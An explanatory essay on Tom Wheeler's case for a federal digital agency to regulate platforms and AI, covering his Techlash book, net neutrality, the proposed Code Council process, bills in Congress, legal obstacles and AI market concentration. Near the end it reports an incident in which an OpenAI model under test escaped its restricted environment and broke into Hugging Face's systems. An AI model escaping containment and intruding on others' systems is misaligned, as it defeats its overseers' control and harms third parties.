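# Tom Wheeler's case for a federal digital agency to regulate AI

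## Tom Wheeler and the argument of "Techlash"

Tom Wheeler is an American businessman and author who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications, from 2013 to 2017. Since leaving office he has argued that Congress should create a specialized agency to oversee digital platforms and artificial intelligence (AI) developers. A digital platform is an online service, such as a search engine, app store or social network, that others depend on to reach users or customers. Wheeler says platform companies have so far regulated themselves, writing and enforcing their own rules with no outside body able to overrule them. The agency he proposes would set obligations in advance, while antitrust enforcement, which targets unlawful monopolies, mergers and agreements, usually proceeds case by case after the conduct has occurred.

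The Brookings Institution, the Washington think tank where Wheeler is a visiting fellow, published his book on the subject, *Techlash*, in 2023. The title is a common word for the public backlash against large technology companies, and the subtitle is "Who Makes the Rules in the Digital Gilded Age?" The original Gilded Age was the period of rapid industrial growth after the American Civil War, named after an 1873 novel by Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner. Twain meant that the splendor of the time hid something baser, as a thin layer of gold hides the material beneath it.

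### Career and net neutrality

Wheeler had worked in the industries he would later regulate. Brookings' profile, *Tom Wheeler*, lists him as a former head of NCTA and CTIA, the trade associations for cable and wireless companies, and as a founder or co-founder of several communications businesses. He was also a partner in a venture capital firm. When President Obama chose him for the FCC, many campaigners for an open internet expected him to side with his old employers. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Tom Wheeler* (2021) describes protesters in his driveway with a "Save the internet!" banner, and the comedian John Oliver comparing the appointment to hiring a dingo as a babysitter.

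Wheeler proved them wrong in February 2015, when his FCC adopted net neutrality rules by a 3–2 party-line vote. Net neutrality is the principle that internet access providers should not control how customers use their networks or discriminate among the websites and services that reach customers through them. The rules treated providers as common carriers, a legal category for businesses that must serve everyone on nondiscriminatory terms. Under President Trump, a new FCC majority repealed the rules in December 2017, again by 3–2.

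The later history of net neutrality depended on how internet access was classified, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. The Communications Act of 1934, as amended, distinguishes heavily regulated "telecommunications services" from lightly regulated "information services", and the FCC can impose net neutrality only if internet access belongs in the first category. For decades courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. This allowed the same appeals court to uphold both the 2015 rules and their repeal. The FCC restored the rules in April 2024. Two months later, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. On January 2, 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit applied its own reading of the statute, held that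 internet access is an information service, and struck down the rules.

In August 2025, four groups that had defended the federal net neutrality rules announced that they would not appeal to the Supreme Court, as Free Press, one of the four, said in *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025). They expect to bring the issue to the Court in a later case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025). California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality rules.

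### The argument step by step

Wheeler had made most of the argument by November 2018, in a lecture that Brookings published as *Who makes the rules in the new gilded age*. He starts from the historian John Steele Gordon's account of what happens when a major new force enters the economy. Entrepreneurs first make enormous fortunes in niches that no rules yet cover. Later, the new businesses begin to harm other people and conflict with the public interest.

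Wheeler's main industrial example is the railroad. It made mass production possible by carrying raw materials to central factories, and it allowed other companies to become very large by using the network. For example, Gustavus Swift's refrigerated railcar of 1878 let him slaughter cattle at scale in Chicago and ship only the edible cuts, at prices local butchers could not match. Wheeler compares Swift's effect on butchers to Google's effect on local advertising. Internet access providers such as Comcast and Verizon correspond to the railroads, and the platforms correspond to the businesses that depended on them.

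Wheeler's next point is that the people who control the technology write its rules. In Brookings' *Big Tech won. Now what?* (2023), an article that accompanied the book's release, he pairs Mark Zuckerberg's motto "Move fast and break things" with the financier J. P. Morgan's remark that men who own property "can do what they like with it". He takes both to mean "we make the rules". (Brookings discloses there that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are among its unrestricted donors.) His most concrete example of a company-made rule is the privacy policy. The 2018 lecture cites a Carnegie Mellon study which estimated that reading the policies of every website the average American visits would take 76 eight-hour days. A company can also change its policy whenever it likes. Wheeler thinks the companies have followed their interests where nobody stopped them, but he does not consider them wicked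 and says that "nobody expects them to act like the Red Cross".

Wheeler then lists the harms of each period. Industrial companies sold unsafe products, exploited workers, ruined local businesses and formed monopolies. Digital platforms have reduced privacy and competition, and have damaged truth and trust by selecting content to hold attention. His evidence for concentration, as of October 2023, includes Google's 92% share of search queries, Windows' 70% share of the world's computers, Apple's 55% share of US smartphone sales and Amazon's 39% share of US online retail. Google's share of search looks like a monopoly, but Amazon's figure is weaker evidence because it leaves out everything people buy in stores.

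Finally, the public responds with law, as when Congress passed antitrust statutes, protected food and workers, and gave regulators power over the railroads. Wheeler's model is Theodore Roosevelt, who wanted government to keep "the great highways of commerce" open to all on equitable terms. The railroads argued that existing laws were enough, and Wheeler sees the same argument in the FCC's 2017 repeal. This last step has not happened at the federal level for digital technology, so his history supports a recommendation better than a forecast.

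### Why Wheeler rejects the "Fourth Industrial Revolution"

Wheeler draws heavily on industrial history, but he thinks the World Economic Forum's name for the digital era, the "fourth industrial revolution", is misleading. Wheeler (2020) gives two reasons in *Placing a visible hand on the digital revolution*, one about growth and one about assets.

Wheeler cites the economist Robert Gordon, who found that annual growth in output per hour fell from 2.8% in the mid-20th century to 1.6% as the digital era emerged, apart from a burst between 1996 and 2004. Wheeler argues from these figures that digital technology revolutionized consumer services but produced nothing on the scale of the original industrial revolution. The data end in 2014, so they cannot show how today's AI will affect productivity.

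His other reason, which is more important for policy, is that data can be reused. Once one firm burns a ton of coal, no other firm can use it, but many firms can share the same data, and each digital product generates more data for the next. In *How Our Last Gilded Age Can Help Us Thrive Today*, his summary of the book, Wheeler adds that industry replaced or augmented human muscle, whereas digital technology does the same for human thought.

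From this he concludes that regulators should not copy the methods of the industrial era. The older agencies adopted the slow, top-down, rule-bound management style of the factories they supervised. Wheeler wants a regulator that works more like a software company and revises its requirements as products change. There is some tension in this argument, because the more he stresses how different digital business is, the less the industrial precedents can prove. But he uses the precedents to show that oversight is needed and the differences to show what kind, and both claims can be true.

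### Existing agencies or a new one

Wheeler bases his historical case for a new agency on earlier regulators. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) for railroads in 1887, the FCC for communications in 1934, specialist regulators for aviation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the financial crisis of 2008. Senator Michael Bennet, who introduced a bill for a digital platform commission, made the same comparison in his endorsement of Wheeler's *Techlash*, citing radio, air travel and pharmaceuticals. When Wheeler and two colleagues first proposed a Digital Platform Agency in 2020, he took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model.

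The opposing view is that the United States already has the regulators it needs. One of them is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. In April 2023 Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, joined officials from three other agencies in pledging to apply existing law to automated systems. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said in the FTC's announcement. Laws against fraud and hiring discrimination, for example, still apply when people use AI.

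Wheeler grants much of this. In Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, from June 2023, he praises Khan's sentence and agrees that current statutes cover old abuses that AI makes cheaper, such as voice-cloning scams. He objects that they do not cover other harms, such as the mass collection of personal data, which regulators had failed to control before AI arrived, or new risks that nobody can yet list. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, he points out that the FTC's principal statute dates from 1914. He also argues that separate regulators handling AI in their own sectors do not amount to a national policy. On the podcast *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (2024), by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, he added that current agencies lack the necessary culture, structure and personnel.

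Alex Engler, a researcher at Brookings, takes a middle position and would keep the existing agencies but give them stronger powers. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* lists some of these powers. Regulators could require companies to disclose their use of AI, let people opt out of algorithmic decisions, and obtain access to training data and models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a harder problem for Wheeler in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. The usual reason to create an agency is to gather a distinct kind of expertise, but AI in medicine and AI in lending may call for different kinds, which other agencies already have.

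Wheeler's own experience at the FCC offers evidence both for and against his case for a new agency. The net neutrality litigation supports his argument that the statutes are too old. Now that courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of the law, a regulator that extends a 1914 or 1934 statute to new technology risks losing in court. But Congress could solve that problem by passing a new statute, and it could give new powers to the FTC as easily as to a new agency. Expertise did not protect net neutrality either, since the FCC was the specialist agency and gave up its authority over internet access within a year of a change of president.

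### How far the railroad analogy holds

Some of the sharpest criticism of the analogy predates the book. After a congressman called technology executives "cyber barons", Sperry (2020) attacked both halves of the comparison in *The Myth of the Cyber Barons*. Following the historian Burton Folsom, he separates "political entrepreneurs", who grew rich on subsidies and favors, from "market entrepreneurs" such as Rockefeller and Carnegie, who cut prices drastically. He puts the technology companies in the second group, arguing that Google and Facebook charge users nothing because advertisers pay, and that people who use a service voluntarily must think they benefit.

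Free digital services do differ from the railroads, because the farmer's complaint was about the rate, he often had only one line within reach, and a regulator cannot lower a price of zero. Wheeler would answer that users give up personal information in exchange. He also says that the first Gilded Age delivered wonderful products at low prices, so low prices alone do not refute him. Sperry's inference that people benefit from the services they use is also weaker than he suggests. Heavy use shows that people prefer a service to the available alternatives, but not that they would accept the same data practices from a company with strong rivals, and it leaves out anyone who is harmed without being a user. The closest modern equivalent of the farmer is probably the app developer or merchant, who pays to reach customers and may find the platform's owner competing against him. Sperry acknowledges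 the problem of owners competing with their customers but treats it as a complication.

Platforms can change their software overnight, while a rail line stays in place for decades. Wheeler sees this as a reason for a more agile regulator. His critics see it as a reason for caution, and they can point to the record of the old agencies. In her speech *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures* (2019), then FTC commissioner Christine Wilson describes a railroad that developed a more efficient grain car and asked to cut its rates by 60%. The ICC refused, partly to protect barge operators, and customers paid the higher rate for four years until the railroad won in the Supreme Court. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, routinely kept new competitors off existing routes. Congress abolished both agencies. Between 1974 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted price of a flight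 from New York to Los Angeles fell from $1,442 to $268.

Wilson's history seriously undermines the use of railroad regulation as a success story. It also shows that Wheeler is wrong to date the railroad law to 1905, since Congress created the ICC in 1887 and strengthened its power over rates in 1906. The first expert agency thus needed almost twenty years and further legislation to gain the powers Wheeler admires. Communications regulation has a mixed record too. Jamison, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, note that the government had protected monopolies for nearly a century in some of the markets Congress opened in 1996.

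Still, Wilson's worst examples involve agencies that set prices and decided who could enter a market, powers Wheeler says he does not want. The Federal Aviation Administration, Wheeler's preferred model, regulates safety and still exists. His proposal is more vulnerable to Wilson's criticism on the duty to deal, which requires a business that others depend on to serve them on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. The ICC began with a similar requirement. Wilson argues that it sounded simple, yet Congress had to return to it in 1903, 1906, 1910 and 1920.

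Another objection is that platforms operate across borders, whereas Congress could regulate the entire American rail network. The Atlantic Council, a think tank that favors international solutions, called the 2020 proposal "nation-state focused" and better suited to the 20th century. Wheeler replied that a domestic agency would let the United States lead. By January 2026 his emphasis had shifted. In remarks published by the French telecommunications regulator, Wheeler (2026) praised the European practice of central guidance with national enforcement and said that countries need compatible but not necessarily identical rules. The objection has less force for the companies he has most in mind, since they are American and a US regulator could regulate them at home.

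### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked *Techlash* (2023). Barack Obama put it on a reading list about AI in November 2023. Library Journal called its solutions "complicated but feasible". Publishers Weekly found Wheeler persuasive on why technology executives cannot regulate themselves, but thought his recommendations "somewhat unspecific". Its review singled out two of them, privacy as the default setting and interoperability, which would let someone on one social network keep in touch with friends on another.

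Kirkus Reviews praised *Techlash* for its "rock-solid plan" but doubted that anyone would carry it out. The reviewer acknowledged widespread distrust of technology companies but said it had not become an organized demand for regulation, and that the companies had spent heavily on political protection. The reviewer also saw no obvious successor to Roosevelt in either party.

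## The proposed digital agency and how it would make rules

In August 2020 Wheeler published a design for the agency with Phil Verveer, a lawyer who had advised him at the FCC, and Gene Kimmelman, a consumer advocate who had worked on antitrust at the Justice Department. *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* called it the Digital Platform Agency. The agency would supervise the consumer-facing business of digital companies with significant market power. The president would appoint three commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, for staggered five-year terms, and no more than two could belong to the same party.

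### The agency's powers

Congress would give the agency two principles from the common law, which judges develop case by case. The duty of care requires a business to foresee and reduce the harm its products or services may cause. It made railroads responsible for hot cinders that set fire to barns near the track. In 1916 a New York court applied it to Buick over a faulty wooden wheel, even though another company had made the wheel. The duty to deal once required a ferryman to carry anyone who wanted to cross the river. In 1860 Congress required telegraph operators to transmit messages impartially, in the order they arrived.

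The duty of care would require platforms to handle personal data prudently and design their products to limit privacy and security risks. The duty to deal would require them to let competing services connect to theirs, let users take their data elsewhere, and stop unfairly favoring their own products. One precedent is the FCC's 2003 rule that let mobile customers keep their phone numbers when they changed carriers. Wheeler later extended the duty to deal to AI models.

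The duty to deal would apply only to "systemically important" platforms, a term that *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* borrows from the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A platform could qualify by dominating a market or providing an essential service, and the agency would write the detailed criteria. The duty of care would apply to more companies and is meant to protect values that other laws do not, such as privacy and the security of personal information.

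The Justice Department and the FTC would keep their antitrust powers. The new agency would advise them on mergers and investigations, and would monitor important platforms that are under court orders. Wheeler and his co-authors think antitrust enforcement is necessary but too slow to be enough on its own. The government sued American Express in October 2010, for example, and the Supreme Court did not resolve the case until June 2018. Antitrust law also does little about misinformation or poor data security, which more competition would not necessarily fix.

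### How a risk becomes a rule

The agency would regulate mainly through behavioral codes, which are conduct rules that industry and other experts draft and the agency approves and enforces. One model is the fire code. Manufacturers and insurers began writing common standards for sprinklers in 1895, and governments have since given many such standards the force of law. *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* sets out the procedure for platforms in an appendix. In his April 2023 article for Brookings, Wheeler applied a simpler version to AI, in which the agency would identify and quantify a risk, have a code written to reduce it, and penalize companies that broke the code. Requirements would vary with the risk, so AI in an online game would face fewer of them than AI that affects personal or national security.

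The following case is an illustration and does not come from Wheeler. Suppose that a popular chatbot sometimes gives teenagers dangerous advice about dieting.

The public, the industry, the agency or a standing Code Council could start the process. In this case, a parents' group might petition the agency. If the commissioners voted to proceed, their staff could subpoena documents to find out how often the chatbot gives such advice and how many minors receive it. In Wheeler's June 2023 version, also published by Brookings, the agency would also set a deadline and present a report, which he compares to a prosecutor's brief, on the problem and possible remedies. He does not say how to measure a risk or how large it must be before the agency acts. Staff could count dangerous answers fairly easily, but they would struggle to estimate how many teenagers those answers had harmed.

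The Code Council would then have up to six months to gather evidence and recommend a code. Half its members would represent industry and half the public, and the chair would alternate between the two sides each year. For the chatbot, the Council might tell companies to test their models in simulated conversations with teenagers, refer users in danger to human help and report serious incidents. Members who disagreed could file minority reports. The 2020 paper does not say who would appoint the members or how the Council would break a tie.

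Next, the agency would take public comments for up to three months. The commissioners could adopt the draft, reject it or amend it line by line, and would have to publish their reasons. For example, if the Council had proposed annual testing, the commissioners could instead require testing before every major release. The proposal sets no deadline for this decision.

The agency could write the rule itself if the Council deadlocked or produced a weak code, or it could bypass the Council from the start. It would publish a proposal, hear comments for up to six months, and wait at least six months before adopting the rule, except in an emergency. Wheeler had seen why a regulator needs this power when he helped write the wireless industry's consumer code, which the companies offered as an alternative to regulation. Each company could effectively veto the text. Years later, as FCC chairman, he asked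 the industry to let customers unlock phones they had paid for. All the major companies agreed, but some others did not.

Once a code was in force, the agency could fine a chatbot company that skipped the tests, or order it to comply. Anyone harmed by a violation would have three years to bring a claim, either before the agency or in federal court. The proposal does not specify the size of the fines or whether a company that had followed the code could still be liable if a teenager came to harm. In June 2023 Wheeler added a final step, in which an advisory group would track the results and identify new problems.

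Wheeler also leaves unclear which AI companies the agency would cover. The 2020 design focuses on dominant platforms, but a dangerous chatbot could come from a small startup. In his April 2023 article, Wheeler extends the agency to consumer-facing AI services but does not specify a size below which companies would be exempt.

### Three challenges for AI regulation

Wheeler's June 2023 article for Brookings describes three challenges: the speed of AI development, what to regulate, and who should regulate and how. On speed, he notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 only four months after ChatGPT. He compares regulators to Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. As a remedy, he proposes one agency whose main job is AI.

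Wheeler divides the problems to regulate into old abuses such as fraud, the existing harms of digital platforms, and new risks from AI itself. For the new risks, he combines the duty of care with transparency, safety and responsibility. He regards the last three as only ideals until a regulator turns them into requirements. Transparency would include access to models for outside researchers and labels on AI-generated audio and video.

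Wheeler argues that the first government to act tends to set the terms for everyone else, as the European Union did with its 2018 privacy law. He wanted the United States to create a digital agency before European AI rules became the default. He also thought that how the agency made rules would matter as much as whether it existed, a point on which he disagreed with some of the executives who supported a new regulator.

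### Codes or licenses

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate Judiciary Committee on May 16, 2023, that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw licenses and enforce safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed something similar. Nine days after his testimony, however, Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law.

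Wheeler objected that licenses protect the companies that already have them. A new competitor would have to win over a regulator as well as customers, and large companies have more political influence. Altman's threshold would partly answer this objection by exempting small developers, but a competitor would still need a license just as it became large enough to threaten the leaders. Codes can also favor established companies, which can more easily afford to comply and to send experts to a council. Wheeler allowed that some form of licensing might have a role.

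Licensing has a clear advantage where harm would be irreversible. A licensing agency can keep a model off the market until its developer shows that it is safe, whereas Wheeler's process would often begin after the product is in use. Acting that late is reasonable for dieting advice, which a company can correct, but much less suitable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A code could require tests before release, but the 2020 paper rejects relying on prior approval in general because it considers this inappropriate for fast-moving technology.

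### Bills in Congress

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in May 2022 with Wheeler's endorsement (Hendrix, *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*, 2022). Bennet reintroduced it with Senator Peter Welch of Vermont two days after Altman's testimony. The new version covered AI products by extending the definition of a digital platform to services offering content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes" (Nextgov, *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency*, 2023).

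The 2023 bill resembles the 2020 design but has five commissioners instead of three. They could make rules, investigate companies and impose fines, according to a summary from Senator Michael Bennet's office, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2024). They could also require systemically important platforms to undergo audits and explain their algorithms. A Code Council would recommend standards, which would become binding only with the commission's approval. Its 18 seats would be split equally among platforms, public-interest and academic experts, and technical experts, according to a longer summary from Bennet's office (2024). Industry would have a third of the guaranteed seats, compared with half in Wheeler's version. The bill also required an age-appropriate design code and standards for age verification, Axios (2023) reported, so the commission would have had to address at least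 some risks to minors.

The bill got no further than its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), a page on a legislative tracking site. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed their own digital commission in July 2023. Their bill got no further than the Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023). Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

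Keith (2026) reported in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create 'Digital FCC'* that Welch and Bennet revived their proposal in September 2026. Unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects look poor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled that month and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

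Other senators have taken up parts of Wheeler's program. In *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, Gold (2026) reported on a measure that would have the existing FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models. That last power is closer to Altman's licensing than to Wheeler's codes.

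### Capture by industry

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. An obvious objection to Wheeler's Code Council is that it would be vulnerable to capture, since regulated companies would hold half the seats and help draft their own rules.

The ICC, the railroad regulator that Wheeler cites as a precedent, is the classic example of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became US attorney general the next year, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the ICC. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to become friendlier to the railroads as it aged. In 1935 Congress gave the ICC control over trucking, with the railroads' support, and the commission then kept out some new truckers who might have competed with the railroads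 for freight. But the ICC sometimes ruled against the railroads, and before the First World War it refused them general rate increases that they badly wanted.

Wheeler and his co-authors would leave the final decision to the commissioners, make submissions to the Council public, and give the agency its own power to investigate. The precedents they cite in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* offer mixed evidence that such supervision works. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body, regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2012 Congress's auditors found that the level of SEC oversight had varied and needed strengthening.

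Britain's Open Banking program is more encouraging. Banks had resisted an earlier scheme for sharing customer data, so in 2016 the competition authority ordered the nine largest to fund and build common standards under a trustee it appointed. By mid-2020, another 90 banks were following the program's practices, although the order did not cover them.

Companies can agree on technical standards more easily than on rules of conduct. Every phone company gains when its customers can call other networks, but a platform may gain from a weak privacy code. Wheeler's staffing plan adds to the risk of weak rules. He wants commissioners who have managed in the digital world, and many of them would come from the companies they would regulate. His own career shows that a former lobbyist can act against his old industry, but Congress cannot assume that every appointee will. The smaller share of seats that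 Bennet would give industry is therefore an improvement on the 2020 plan.

### Slowness

A code could take nine months to go through the Council, plus the commissioners' time to decide, and lawsuits could delay it further. Nine months alone is more than twice the interval between ChatGPT and GPT-4. Open Banking did not become widely usable until late summer 2019, about three years after the order. Wheeler's favorite example of a standard that keeps up with technology is the mobile phone standard. New generations of it arrive roughly every ten years, though engineers revise it in between.

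The alternatives are often slower, as the American Express case shows. When Wheeler and his co-authors wrote, Congress had passed no major law on new technology since 1996. A code can also outlast the products that prompted it. A requirement to test chatbots for dangerous advice to minors would apply to the next model as well as the current one, while a rule specifying a particular filter might soon be obsolete. Nine months is acceptable for a persistent problem, but the agency would need its emergency exception for a sudden one, and Wheeler and his co-authors do not define what counts as an emergency.

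### Legal weakness

The agency's legal position has worsened since 2020. Wheeler and his co-authors advised Congress to make companies' obligations "as general and flexible as circumstances permit". After the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, a court would decide for itself whether a general duty of care covers a chatbot's dieting advice. Congress could reduce the risk of courts overruling the agency by expressly authorizing the agency to define the duty within certain limits, which *Loper Bright* still allows.

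A more recent Supreme Court ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, affects the commissioners. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging the neglect or misconduct that the statute required. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that he could do so. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. It reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its leaders.

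The Digital Platform Agency would have similar powers, so its commissioners could not expect protection from dismissal either. Limiting each party to two commissioners would help little if the president could dismiss the third. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, warned that the ruling would upset the structure of agencies that Congress had created for nonpartisan expertise. The majority replied that "independent" agencies had never been free of politics and often became more subservient to Congress instead.

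Congress can still create the agency, and the main alternative, the FTC, has lost the same protection. But the agency's policies would probably be less stable. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects that policy may become more volatile from one president to the next. Net neutrality rules already changed with the FCC's majority, and a new president can now fire commissioners instead of waiting for their terms to end.

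Gibson Dunn also points to Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion, which urged the Court to enforce other limits on agencies. These include the nondelegation doctrine, which restricts how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate, and the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization for decisions of great importance. A broad duty of care for the whole digital economy would be vulnerable to challenge under both. The Court also held in 2024 that the SEC must go before a jury to obtain civil penalties for securities fraud, partly because the claim resembled common-law fraud. Wheeler stresses the common-law origin of his proposed duties, which would help a company facing fines argue that it too has a right to a jury.

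Congress could meet many of these objections by defining the duties in more detail and sending penalty cases to court, but the agency would then lose some of the flexibility that Wheeler considers its main advantage. The right of injured people to sue is the part of his plan best protected from a hostile president, because the president cannot fire private plaintiffs.

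## Control of AI models and computing power

In his writing from 2025 and 2026, Wheeler applies his argument to the companies that supply AI to other businesses. He calls them "Big AI", the few firms that control the leading models and the computing power behind them. In *From open internet to open intelligence* (Brookings, 2026), which he adapted from a speech in Brussels, he argues that AI is repeating the history of the internet.

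In Wheeler's account, companies such as Google and Facebook could start small because the internet's technical standards were open and network owners carried everyone's traffic. Once these companies dominated their markets, they closed their own systems and favored their own products. He expects the big technology companies to use the money, data and computing power they gained that way to control AI too. This history fits Google, Microsoft and Amazon better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic, two young companies that he ranks with Google as the dominant model builders. Newcomers could evidently still reach the top of the market, although they needed the older companies' computers.

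### Who controls each layer

Wheeler divides AI into layers, each depending on the one below. Chips are at the bottom. Cloud companies put them in data centers and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train and run foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies use to build applications. Middleware, such as programming interfaces and plug-ins, connects the applications to the models.

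In December 2025 Wheeler said that three companies control "two-thirds of all the cloud compute capacity in the United States", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). A month later, Wheeler's *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation* (2026) gave the same share for the whole world. Two published estimates are close to the worldwide figure, but they measure spending rather than capacity, and neither is for the United States alone. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), using Synergy's data, reported that their share was 67% in the second quarter of 2026.

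The research group Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from cloud providers, so they depend partly on competitors. But Epoch AI also estimates that the best-funded AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Smaller developers may therefore be able to rent capacity, though perhaps not at a price they can afford.

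Most leading models are closed, meaning customers can send requests to them but cannot download them. Wheeler cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. On those figures, closed models earn about six times as much per unit of use as open ones. Wheeler attributes their dominance to lock-in, the cost and risk of moving an application to another model. He says hundreds of applications faced expensive migrations when OpenAI changed its interfaces to GPT-3.5. Customers may also pay more because closed models do some jobs better, and we cannot tell from the two percentages how much each explanation matters.

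In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, say middleware is similarly concentrated but give no market shares. Applications are the most open layer, and Wheeler thinks most of AI's economic value will come from them.

The label "Big AI" covers companies with different sources of power. Only Google is among the leaders in both cloud computing and models. Amazon and Microsoft are powerful mainly in cloud computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic mainly in models.

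### Accountability, access, agency and action

Wheeler and Baer published their article on March 31, 2026, eleven days after the White House released a national policy framework for AI. They objected that the framework listed the effects of AI without addressing who controls it, and they offered four principles of their own.

Accountability means the people who control AI's essential capabilities must answer for their decisions about model behavior, data and deployment. Access means other companies can connect to models, middleware and computing power on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. Without it, Wheeler and Baer write, there is only "innovation by permission". Agency concerns who decides AI's future. They want competitive markets under public-interest rules to decide it, instead of a few chief executives. Action means enforceable obligations, for which they want an expert federal agency.

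The principles of access and agency overlap, because a company that controls what others need gains power over their choices. The last principle, Wheeler's existing proposal for a digital agency, contains most of the practical content. He and Baer have also written a book, *Power & Peril: Big Tech, Big AI, and the Fight for the Digital Future*, which their article announced as forthcoming from Brookings Press.

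In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Neil Chilson (2026) of the Abundance Institute defended the White House framework against critics who had called it empty. He compared it to a term sheet, the outline that parties exchange early in a business deal. The framework's seven sections take positions on bills already before Congress, on subjects such as child safety and state AI laws. This is a fair defense of the framework as a negotiating document, but Chilson does not list market power among its subjects, so he does not answer Wheeler and Baer's main complaint.

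Their priorities are also open to question, because they consider concentrated control a more immediate danger than "doomsday scenarios" in which machines escape human control. In July 2026, an OpenAI model being tested with deliberately reduced safeguards escaped its restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This appears in the *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), which the Vanderbilt University technology policy specialist gave to a Senate subcommittee. The incident was far from a doomsday scenario, but fair access for competitors would not have prevented it.

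### A rule against unjust discrimination

Two months before that incident, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) had turned the access principle into a specific rule in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. They proposed barring model providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. A provider could not cut off a customer for competing with it, or use customers' data to build copies of their products. The rule is a version of the duty to deal, and Congress or a state legislature could enact it without creating a digital agency.

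The proposal responds to a conflict of interest. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models to companies that make coding tools, but also sells a coding tool of its own, Claude Code. In mid-2025 it cut access for one such customer, Windsurf, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe this as a dominant supplier using a kill switch against a competitor. The example is debatable because Windsurf also used other companies' models, and many businesses would hesitate to supply a firm that their main rival was about to own.

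The following numbers are invented to show how discrimination could work. A startup sells a coding assistant for $20 a month. The average subscriber uses 5 million tokens a month, the small pieces of text that model providers charge for. At $2 per million tokens, the startup pays the model's owner $10 per subscriber. Its other costs are $6, which leaves a profit of $4.

The owner then launches a rival assistant whose other costs match the startup's, but charges its own product only $1 per million tokens, which is what running the model costs. The rival product costs $11 per subscriber, compared with the startup's $16. If the owner sells it for $15, the owner makes $4 per subscriber, and the startup would lose $1 per subscriber by matching the price. The owner could also keep prices the same but answer its own product's requests in two seconds and the startup's in six.

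Under the rule, both products would get the same speed and pay the same $2. Equal speed would solve the second problem, but equal prices would not fully solve the first, because the owner could still sell its assistant for $15. Its application business would lose $1 per subscriber and its model business would make $5, so the company would still make $4. A regulator would also need to check whether the owner's product could cover its costs while paying the price that outsiders pay. Telephone regulators have used such tests.

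In his testimony, Ramzanali applied the rule to "similarly situated customers", which would allow ordinary differences such as bulk discounts. But a company's own product is not normally its customer, so a statute would have to include in-house products explicitly to match the clear intent of the May article.

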